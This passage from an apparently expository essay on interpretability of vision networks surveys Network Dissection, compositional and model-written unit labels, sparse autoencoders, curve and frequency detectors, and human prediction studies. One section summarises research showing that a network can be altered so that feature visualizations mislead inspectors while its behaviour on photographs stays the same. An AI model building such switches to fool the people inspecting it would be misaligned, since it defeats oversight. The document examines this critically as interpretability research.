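| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

The automatic names show the same trend, with colours and textures in the early layers and more objects and parts in the last one. This looks like progress from the picture to the scene, much as Marr's stages would suggest, but it should be interpreted with caution because the names depend on who or what assigns them. For one unit in the fourth layer, the program chose "crosswalk" and the human raters chose "horizontal lines". For another, the raters chose "windows" and the program chose a chequered texture. In each case, one name refers to a thing in the world and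 the other to a pattern in the picture, and both fit the images well enough to be chosen.

To compare whole networks, the researchers counted how many different concepts had a matching unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, so deeper networks generally did better. These are all convolutional networks from before 2018, and the order may not carry over to later vision transformers. Training on places produced more matches than training on objects, perhaps because a scene consists of many objects and detecting them helps the network recognize it. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units added many matched concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

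The training task also mattered. *Self-supervised* networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as putting the shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order. In these networks, the researchers found many units that matched textures but few that matched objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, as expected, because its input contained no colour. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes all these counts but not the order of the networks. The comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than any claim about how many lamp detectors a network has.

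### Rotating the axes

A sceptic might suspect that a program with so many names to choose from would find a name for anything. Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing the units together. Suppose that the activation *a* of one unit follows lamps and the activation *b* of another follows beds. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with

(*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2

We can still recover *a* and *b* from the new pair, so a later layer could compute everything it could before. But one of the new units responds to lamps and beds alike, and the other responds to beds except where there are lamps.

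When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. To check that the rotation had done no damage, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers after the rotated one and got an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation.

This is good evidence that the names aren't just a product of the long list, because the program had the same list and the same images both times. It also counts against an earlier claim, which Bau and colleagues quote, that individual units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. For some random combinations, such as one for heads, the images that activated them most strongly looked consistent, but the IoU over the whole image set was lower than for the best single unit. Someone who looked only at the top images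 could have missed this difference.

The experiment also limits what we can conclude from the counts. Rotating the layer removes four fifths of the names, but a weighted sum still recovers exactly the same facts from it, so the layer makes just as much explicit as before. A network whose units have few names could therefore still make a great deal about the scene explicit.

### Combinations of units and of concepts

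Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for concepts spread over several units. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit and used the weighted sum of the masks to predict which pixels belonged to the concept. They then compared the learned combination with the best single unit on images not used for training.

In AlexNet's first layer, a combination of units did at least as well as a single unit for 91.6% of the concepts, and in the fifth layer for 75.7%. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few example images. In the fifth layer, performance peaked with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Individual units also helped represent several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a sensible category that isn't on the list of concepts.

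*Net2Vec* also casts doubt on how Bau and colleagues interpreted the low counts in self-supervised networks. They had inferred that such training is much worse at producing interpretable concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that combining units improved the match five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks but only two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, so at least some of the missing concepts were probably present but spread over many units. The usual objection is that weights fitted to the concept labels can create a match as well as reveal one.

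Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU for each image separately and found that the best single unit for a concept often scored 0 on an image that contained the concept, usually because no activation reached the threshold. The score for the whole set doesn't show these failures, because it adds up the pixels of all images before dividing. A unit could cover the train well in three photographs, miss the trains in the next ten, and still score above 0 on the whole set.

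*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) still examined single units, but matched them to concepts combined with AND, OR and NOT. It studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on places. Network Dissection labels one of the layer's units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten raised it to 0.17. The longer formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to respond to most sports grounds. The formula found for another unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

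Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise was inevitable, because the search for long formulas includes the short ones, so the best score cannot fall. An average of 0.099 is still low. If two regions of equal size have that IoU, each shares about 18% of its pixels with the other, compared with 11% at 0.059.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% combined concepts in a meaningful way and that the other 31% were polysemantic. In 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the concepts had no obvious connection in meaning. One such unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the photographs show that all three have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the program approximated the concept with names of objects. A researcher who read only the formula could easily have called this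 unit polysemantic or thought that it had something to do with buses.

Mu and Andreas built their formulas by *beam search*, which keeps only the ten best partial formulas at each step. It therefore discards a formula whose early parts match the unit poorly, even if the whole formula would match it well. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced an algorithm that always finds the best formula of the permitted kind. When the labelled regions of different concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available, so they were the wrong names if a name is meant to be the best description of its unit.

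La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had already objected that such formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. They proposed dividing the activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

### Labels written by models

All these methods need images in which someone has marked the concepts. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the logical formulas also apply mainly to convolutional networks. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a phrase for each unit and so does not depend on a fixed list of names.

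The researchers behind MILAN took about 20,000 units from seven networks, including a vision transformer, and collected the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Three people described what the regions had in common. From these descriptions, one model learned the probability *p*(*d* | *E*) that a person would give the description *d* for a set of regions *E*, and another learned the probability *p*(*d*) that a person would give it for any unit at all. MILAN looks for a description with a high value of

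log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

The subtraction penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. Suppose there is a 10% probability that people would describe this unit's regions as "an object", compared with 9% for a typical unit. For "grass near animals", the probabilities are 5% and 0.01%. The first phrase is about 1.1 times as likely for this unit as for a typical one and the second is 500 times as likely, so MILAN scores the second higher. The working version gives the subtracted term less weight because otherwise the phrases tend to lose words like "the" and read badly.

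On four networks that MILAN had not been trained on, its phrases scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to phrases that people wrote, on a standard measure for comparing texts. Network Dissection's names scored 0.21 to 0.25, and the logical formulas 0.01 to 0.03. The comparison is probably unfair to the formulas, because nobody would write "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" even after noticing the rails. MILAN also makes mistakes. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, and it sometimes described what was around the highlighted region instead of the region itself. It missed the cupcakes when describing a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents the comparison mainly as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that the phrases are reliable.

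Newer systems don't use human descriptions of units. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) scores candidate words with a model trained on captioned images. MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024) lets a language model run experiments on a unit, for example by generating new images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, kept the logical formulas but replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, which can outline anything the user names, such as "vertical rails". In a ResNet trained on places, the model's outlines worked about as well as human ones. For the highest range of activations, the formulas reached an average IoU of 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. For the lowest range, the figures were 0.212 and 0.219.

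The low score for the highest range is a little awkward, since most methods name a unit after those activations. Size may partly explain it, because weak activations presumably cover larger areas, which overlap more easily with large labelled regions.

There are many ways to produce a label, so the choice of score matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores, including those used for CLIP-Dissect and MAIA. In their opening example, a unit is active for photographs of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not for photographs of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right label is "pet". A common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate the unit and ask whether the label fits. "Pet" gets 1 by this score, but so does "animal", because all three active images show animals. Another score is the share of images matching the label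 that activate the unit. "Pet" gets 1 by this score too, but so do "dog" and "cat". IoU gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. One removes half of the correct labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds incorrect labels, which makes it too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores reliably did: IoU, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The scores that failed include ratings of the top images alone and the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept. MAIA's evaluation used a version of that difference.

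The result supports Bau and colleagues' choice of IoU, although Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests change labels at random, whereas the competing descriptions that matter here differ systematically. "Grass" and "green texture" apply to nearly the same pixels in most photographs, so a score could pass both tests and still distinguish poorly between them.

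### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

The rotation experiment showed that random directions rarely have names, and *Net2Vec* showed that many concepts need several units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the useful directions without starting from any names. Sharma (2026) gives a clear example in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*.

Sharma first trained a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, which it did with an accuracy of 92.2%. The last stage of this network has 768 units, each with a 7-by-7 activation map, so every photograph yields 49 vectors of 768 numbers. The sparse autoencoder turns each vector **h** into 8,192 feature values **z**, and then tries to rebuild **h** from them:

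**z** = ReLU(*W***h** + **b**)

**ĥ** = *V***z** + **b**′

ReLU sets negative values to zero, *W* and *V* are grids of learned weights, and **b** and **b**′ are learned constants. Each column of *V* is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

mean squared error between **ĥ** and **h** + 0.01 × mean of |**z**|

The error term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the other term penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

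An example with two units and three features shows what the penalty does. The features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this vector perfectly from the first two features, with values of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a value of 5. The mean feature value is 7/3 with two features and 5/3 with one, so training favours the single feature. If the combination (3, 4) tends to occur when a propeller is in view, the third feature may represent propellers, though neither unit does so by itself.

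Sharma's autoencoder preserved 99.78% of the variance in the activations of new photographs. To find out what the features stood for, Sharma looked at the 50 patches that activated each one most. Several features had a recognisable theme, such as passenger windows, landing gear or the struts between the wings of a biplane. None of the eight features that Sharma studied closely responded to only one thing. The landing gear feature also responded to engines, for example, and the feature for flap track fairings (the pods under an airliner's wing) responded to various parts of the fuselage.

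These results show that the usual scores are weak evidence that features describe the scene. The score of 99.78% means that the features together retain nearly everything in the network's activations, including any information about lighting and background. The penalty favours descriptions with few active features, and a feature for a common shade of sky could shorten the description as much as a feature for wings.

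The evidence for the names is also limited. The test set has about 1,000 photographs, or about 49,000 patches, so the top 50 for a feature are roughly the top 0.1%. For the landing gear feature, all 50 came from Boeing 737s. The feature might respond to landing gear in general and be strongest on the 737, or it might respond to a visual trait found only in photographs of 737s. The top patches don't show which. For the feature named for the windows of business jets, 90% of the patches came from the Gulfstream family.

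Sharma tested whether features depend on the patches where they are active. Blurring the patch where a feature was active lowered its value by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.03 for a random patch elsewhere in the photograph. Blurring a 3-by-3 block of patches around it lowered the value by 1.58, compared with 0.29 for a random block. So the features respond to roughly the right part of the picture, but the surroundings contribute a great deal. This is a problem for every method that names a feature after the spot where it is active, including those based on IoU, because the cause of the activation may lie next to that spot. Sharma acknowledges that blurring has drawbacks, since a blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training set.

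Sharma reports that Samuel Stevens and colleagues (2025) had already argued that coherent top images are not enough evidence about vision features, and that researchers should also intervene on the features. When Sharma switched off the eight features one at a time, the predicted aircraft family never changed, which a tidy set of patches would not have revealed. The eight may still be real features, with the classifier needing several of them at once.

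### From a match to a meaning

The list of labels limits what a matching procedure can find. Zhou and colleagues mention a unit that detects the corner of a room, which would get no name because Broden has no such label. They also mention units that detect something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, which would overlap too little with "chair" to count as a match. Broden drops words like "left" and "top" from its labels, so matching against it can't reveal that a unit detects only left legs.

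None of Broden's categories covers the distance of a surface, its slant or the light that falls on it, which are the properties Barrow and Tenenbaum wanted in their intrinsic images. This is Broden's most serious gap for telling whether features describe the scene or only the picture. Network Dissection would give no name to a unit that accurately followed the slant of surfaces, or might name it after something that usually slants, such as a roof. A network could also contain a complete distance map and get no match for it.

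The program may choose the wrong label even when the right one is on its list. Suppose a unit responds only to a fine green texture and is active on 10,000 pixels, of which 9,500 show grass and 500 show a green carpet. Another 500 pixels show dry yellow grass, on which the unit is inactive, so grass also covers 10,000 pixels. The IoU with "grass" is 9,500/10,500, or 0.90, more than twenty times the cut-off. The label "green" is also on the list, but it covers every green car, leaf and door. If it covers 40,000 pixels, including all the active ones, its IoU is only 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. The program therefore chooses "grass", a name for something in the world, although the unit would respond to the carpet in exactly the same way.

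Some evidence suggests that real units behave like this. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and continued its training on places. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 117 changed their best match. When the researchers compared the old and new concepts of these units, 47 pairs were similar in shape, 31 in texture and 18 in colour, while only 13 were similar kinds of object. One unit's best match changed from white dogs to waterfalls. This would be expected if the unit had responded to something white and textured all along, and its name changed because the photographs did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training also changed the weights.

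The simplest defense of matching is that Network Dissection measures alignment with human concepts and was built to compare networks. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its image set. On this view, readers are mistaken if they take "lamp detector" as a complete account of a unit.

Another reply is that richer labels reduce the problem. The MILAN paper describes a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without them. A one-word label would have missed this, and green texture alone can't explain it, since the grass is presumably just as green without the animals. But a finer description can still describe the picture rather than the scene, because the unit might respond to green texture only when it is beside something brown and furry.

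A third argument is that the labels allow successful predictions. Mu and Andreas found that their network was more accurate on images where its better-matched units were active, with a correlation of 0.31. They also used the formulas to choose image patches that would change the network's answer in a predictable way when pasted into a photograph. This is better evidence than the match alone, because an unrelated label would not help anyone choose a patch. But a patch of grass also contains green texture, so it would work equally well whether the unit responded to grass or to the texture. In a language network that they also studied, the correlation was −0.60. Its best-matched units mostly responded to shallow cues, such as whether a certain word occurred, so a close match can also indicate that a unit does something simple and unreliable.

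Scoring a label only on the pixels where it differs from rival labels would help. In the example of the green texture, these are the 500 pixels of carpet and the 500 pixels of dry grass. The unit is active on all of the carpet and none of the dry grass, so its IoU with "grass" falls from 0.90 to 0 on these pixels. They make up less than a tenth of the pixels in the original calculation, and a collection of ordinary photographs may contain even fewer, so researchers who want to separate such labels usually have to make the images themselves.

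## Can people tell what a feature stands for?

A person who studies a unit can check a guess by drawing new images, and so isn't limited to a list of labels. *Zoom In* is based on thousands of hours of such work by Olah and his colleagues, mostly on a single network, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). This convolutional network from 2014 was trained to name objects using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Olah and his colleagues' work is probably the most thorough attempt to show that features are intelligible.

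### Optimising an image to excite a unit

*Feature visualization* produces an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise. At each step, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation φ(*x*), and then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

*x* ← *x* + η∇φ(*x*)

Here the gradient ∇φ(*x*) lists the effect of every pixel, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

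For the small edge filter with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right, the gradient is the filter's own weights. Every step therefore darkens the left column, brightens the right one and leaves the middle one as the noise it started with. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, the process ends with black on the left, white on the right and an activation of 3 × 255 = 765.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that when an image is optimised from noise to activate a unit, anything the optimisation adds is there because it raised the activation. By contrast, the photographs that most strongly activate one unit in InceptionV1 often show clocks, and a viewer can't tell from these alone whether the unit responds to clocks or to curved outlines. The optimised image for the same unit shows a curve and no clock.

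Optimising an image to activate a unit in a later layer tends to produce what looks like noise, so researchers add rules, such as shifting and rotating the image a little between steps. They can also optimise several images at once and reward differences between them, which should reveal whether a unit responds to more than one thing. These rules make the images easier to interpret, but part of what a viewer sees then comes from the researchers' choices.

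### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The unit with the clocks belongs to a family of ten units in one of InceptionV1's early layers. Each seems to respond to curves in one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these units detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes many of the experiments.

The first argument is that feature visualization produces curves every time, even when the optimization also rewards variety. The second is that the photographs that activate the unit most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. To check this across the unit's full range of activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. Strong activations nearly always came from images with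 curves.

However, most of the images that activate the unit do so only weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation. If one image gives an activation of 500 and a hundred others give 5 each, the one image contributes as much as the hundred combined. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity.

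The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. They used a technique that draws whatever in a photograph activated the unit, and the drawings often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They concluded that the unit sometimes detects curves better than a person does. That may be true, but the technique builds its drawings from the earlier units that feed the curve detector. Some of these also detect curves, so the drawings might well have looked curved even where the photograph had no curve.

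The third argument avoids this problem because it uses drawn curves whose properties are known exactly. Some simple drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. The response didn't depend much on colour or on whether the shape was filled in, and it rose steadily as the researchers rounded off a sharp corner. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations. Someone who knows that the unit detects curves can therefore predict its general behaviour but not every response.

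For the fourth argument, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. As the photographs turned, that unit's activation fell gradually while that of the next unit in the family rose. Together, the family's ten units covered nearly all orientations.

The last three arguments come from the network's weights. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each earlier, cruder curve unit to each later one. Where the two units have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places. Where their orientations are opposite, the weights are negative. In the next layer, the units that draw on the curve detectors respond to things with curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a small network by hand according to this explanation, and it behaved much like the trained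 units. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reconstruction.

The evidence from the weights is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on which images someone tried, and any other cause of activation would also have to act through the weights. It isn't quite complete, since the researchers don't understand the role of many small weights, and *Zoom In* allows that the units may have some rare second use. Still, few units in any vision network have passed so many different checks. Chapman could accept all of this evidence, because a curve in an image is the kind of simple pattern he thinks classifiers detect.

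### Dog heads and units with several meanings

The dog-head circuit is a harder case for him. InceptionV1 has to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its units respond to parts of dogs. Some respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right. Over three layers, these units form two mirrored pathways with negative weights between them, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. A later unit adds the two together and responds to a head facing either way.

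*Zoom In* shows that the arrangement of an animal's parts affects whether a unit responds. For example, the units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. The network could have got the same result with a simpler unit that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

If the scene variable is the presence of a dog's head, the direction it faces is a nuisance variable. A unit that stays active when the dog turns round therefore meets one half of the dependence test, but it may do so by combining two patterns in the picture. There is also less evidence than for curves. It consists mainly of visualizations, photographs and weights, because suitable test images of dogs are much harder to draw. *Zoom In* suggests rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles. It leaves to later work the test of whether editing the circuit's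 weights changes the output as predicted.

Other units are polysemantic. One unit in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. This is evidence against the idea that the three share an unnamed property, like the vertical rails shared by the cradles, buses and fire escapes in Mu and Andreas's study.

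*Zoom In* traces how such units can arise. In one layer of InceptionV1, the car unit assembled from wheels and windows responds only to cars. The next layer has no such unit, and the network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and think it saves space. A layer with 500 units has only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A later layer can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

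Superposition makes it much harder to understand a network one unit at a time. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for up to 25 connections. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, one response to this problem, to the same early layers and found that at least some units without a clear meaning contribute to features that have one. This supports the claim in *Zoom In* that the things to study are directions, which are not always single units.

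### Fine detail on one side, blur on the other

Olah and his colleagues expected to find curve detectors, but fifteen units in another early layer surprised them. These units respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They are called high-low frequency detectors, after *spatial frequency*, which measures how quickly brightness changes from place to place. Spatial frequency is high for gravel and low for clear sky.

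High-low frequency detectors are useful for finding the boundaries of objects because a camera usually focuses on one thing and blurs whatever is behind it. The photographs that activate them most strongly include ones of a microphone's mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers, both in front of a blurred background. But they also respond to the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal case and its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concludes that they are not boundary detectors, since they can respond where no object ends.

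So these units describe the picture rather than the scene, and they are an unusually clear example because they fail both halves of the dependence test. A watermark activates them even though it doesn't change the scene. If the photographer brought the background into focus, their activation would presumably fall, although the bird's edges would stay where they were. People can still understand the units. They can say what activates them, have drawn patterns that do so, and have worked out from the weights how the network builds them from one group of units for fine detail and another for smooth areas.

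The next layer uses high-low frequency detectors mostly to find where objects end. Of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. One of them responds along a vertical line to edges, colour contrasts, line ends and changes in spatial frequency, whichever side has the detail.

Dretske's point about the predator applies here, because a state that several different cues can produce is less closely tied to any one of them. But a combination of cues can still describe the picture rather than the scene. Suppose each of the four cues adds 1 to the unit's activation, and the unit responds when the total is at least 2. At the edge of an object where all four are present, bringing the background into focus removes one and leaves 3, so the unit still responds. Watermark text also reaches 3, because it has edges, a colour contrast and a change in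 frequency. Analysing the weights can't establish whether the real unit responds to watermarks as it does to the edges of objects, so this has to be tested with such images.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

Most of this evidence comes from specialists who chose which units to write about. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether visualizations help people in general by giving participants a task with right and wrong answers.

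For each InceptionV1 unit tested, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very little. They had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activated it more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With optimised images as references, participants were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance.

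A second experiment found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. People did only slightly better on units that specialists had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Photographs don't necessarily give a better understanding of a unit, because the new images were photographs too and came from the same extremes. If the references for a curve detector are full of clocks and one of the two new photographs shows a clock, a participant can match clock to clock and be right without noticing the curve. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to account for how units behave on natural images. That is a fair standard for usefulness, but it rewards people for learning what usually accompanies the cause. The researchers also admit that they were often surprised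 that participants had found the right image and didn't know how the participants had done it. Evidently people can predict a unit's response without anyone being able to state what the unit stands for, and intelligibility includes both.

A later experiment was designed to test whether people could distinguish what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, started with a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels over part of it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knew that a unit responded to dogs' eyes, and not to the whole face, should have expected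 a square over the eyes to lower the activation most.

| Experiment | No references | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, choosing between two photographs | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, choosing between two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Without references, participants scored 60%, presumably because they guessed that a unit responds to the main object. References of any kind raised this by only about seven points, and optimised images had no clear advantage over photographs. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area.

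This is a disappointing result for a method whose main attraction is that it shows causes. But the test may be somewhat too crude, because the square covers about 16% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and would often hide both a dog's eyes and much of its face. People found one unit easy, which responded to something yellow and black, but they did little better than chance on most units.

### Larger networks and a measure without people

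Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks to see whether newer ones are easier to understand. Newer networks might be easier because a larger network has more units, so there is less need for each to have several meanings, and because networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's. The researchers used the task of choosing between two photographs and collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

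The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all of them. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. With optimised images as references, people tended to score lower for networks that classified more accurately.

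Even the 80% overstates how well people understand the units, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply. Sharma's top patches and most of the automatic labels come from the same extremes, so they probably describe each unit in the range where it is easiest to interpret. The nine networks are small by current standards, so units might become clearer at some much larger size, but the experiment found no sign of a trend in that direction.

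Testing people is slow, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program that estimates how similar two images look to a person. The program calculates how much more similar each of the two new photographs is to the strong references than to the weak ones, and picks the photograph with the larger difference. If photograph A's similarities are 0.7 and 0.3, and B's are 0.5 and 0.4, the differences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the program picks A. The unit's score is the share of correct picks. These scores agreed well with the human results, and the researchers could then apply the measure to hundreds of networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have units with lower scores.

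This program only compares pictures and uses no hypothesis about the unit, yet it does well on the units that people do well on. People may therefore also be solving the task by resemblance, without working out what the unit detects.

### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can change a unit's visualization almost at will while the network classifies photographs as before. The trick exploits the fact that optimisation starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. It adds a small circuit that distinguishes the two kinds of input and switches between two behaviours:

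φ′(*x*) = φ(*x*) if *x* looks like a photograph, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

Suppose φ responds to dogs and ψ to a chessboard pattern. On every photograph, the altered unit gives the same output as the original dog unit. But feature visualization begins in the region where ψ applies, so each step makes the image more like a chessboard. Someone who relied on the optimized image would conclude that the unit does not respond to dogs.

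This was deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such switches. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process optimised images quite differently from photographs through many of their layers. Feature visualization therefore shows something that causes a unit's activation to rise, but that may not be what raises it when the network processes a photograph. This matters more for the thousands of units for which an optimised image is the main evidence than for the curve detectors, where photographs, drawings and weights all support the same interpretation.

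### Has this kind of work held up?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object more broadly to the project of explaining networks from their smallest parts upward in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In their view, the method has produced exciting results for more than a decade, but none has lasted. Feature visualization is one of their examples. They note that units often respond to several unrelated things, and that visualizations tend to look strange and abstract unless they are hand-picked.

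Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a reason to expect failure. The weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably have been far smaller. So an explanation that short must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather study patterns of activity across many units, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

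The charge of hand-picking is weaker than it sounds. AI Frontiers illustrates it with an image from a paper by Borowski and colleagues, but they found that random units were almost as predictable as hand-picked ones. The argument about length applies to explanations of a whole network. Olah and his colleagues make much smaller claims, such as that certain weights produce a curve detector, and anyone can test these claims by changing the weights.

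However, accumulating small claims takes a long time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, even though these were only ten fairly simple units. The point about unusual cases also fits the prediction results, which were good at the extremes of a unit's range and poor elsewhere. The proposed alternative still has the problem examined here, because a pattern across many units is also a feature and can track grass instead of cows, just as a single unit can.

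### Features without names

Another criticism is that people are wrong to call a feature meaningful only if they recognise it. Language already has names for many of the concepts in text, but even the vocabularies of painters, photographers and lighting experts cover only a fraction of what they see in images. Anyone who looks through an image generator's output will notice regularities in how light falls or cloth hangs that the program has clearly learned, but will struggle to describe them. If the most useful features are of this kind, people who look for familiar ones will overlook them or dismiss them as noise.

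High-low frequency detectors support this argument. No labelled image set had a category for them, and they seemed odd until someone worked out what they were for. Now they have a name and are easy to explain. But there is no strong reason to think every useful feature would eventually become familiar in this way. For instance, a robot could steer by a mixture of slant and distance that might never get a name.

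Someone could defend any unit, even the one for cat faces and car fronts, by saying that it stands for something we have no word for. So a nameless feature needs other evidence in its favour. One option is the prediction task, which doesn't require words because participants only choose between images. Another is to vary the scene and measure the feature's response. For example, an experimenter can change the slant and the distance of a surface separately and find the proportion in which the feature combines them, without naming the feature. By that standard, a nameless feature could describe the scene better than many features with good names.

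### Right predictions for the wrong reason

*Zoom In* defines a feature as meaningful if it responds to "an articulable property of the input". The input is an image, so a feature can be meaningful without describing the scene. "Curve" and "floppy ear" both qualify, although a curve is a shape in the picture and a floppy ear is part of an animal. *Zoom In* also says that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

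The prediction experiments can't reliably distinguish a correct hypothesis about a unit from a mistaken one that usually gives the same answers. Suppose a unit responds only to the texture of fur. The reference images that strongly activate it show dogs, so a participant decides that it detects dogs. In 96 of 100 pairs, the choice is between a furry dog and something without fur, such as a bus, and the participant is right every time. In the other four, the choice is between a fur rug and a hairless dog, and the participant is wrong. The mistaken hypothesis scores 96% and the correct one 100%, a gap about as large as the margins of error in Borowski and colleagues' results. If the test photographs are only those that activate the unit most or least in an ordinary collection, they may include no such rugs or hairless dogs, and both hypotheses would then score 100%.

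Covering part of the image may not help either, because a square over the dog hides both the animal and its fur. As with rival labels, we can tell the two hypotheses apart only in cases where their predictions differ.

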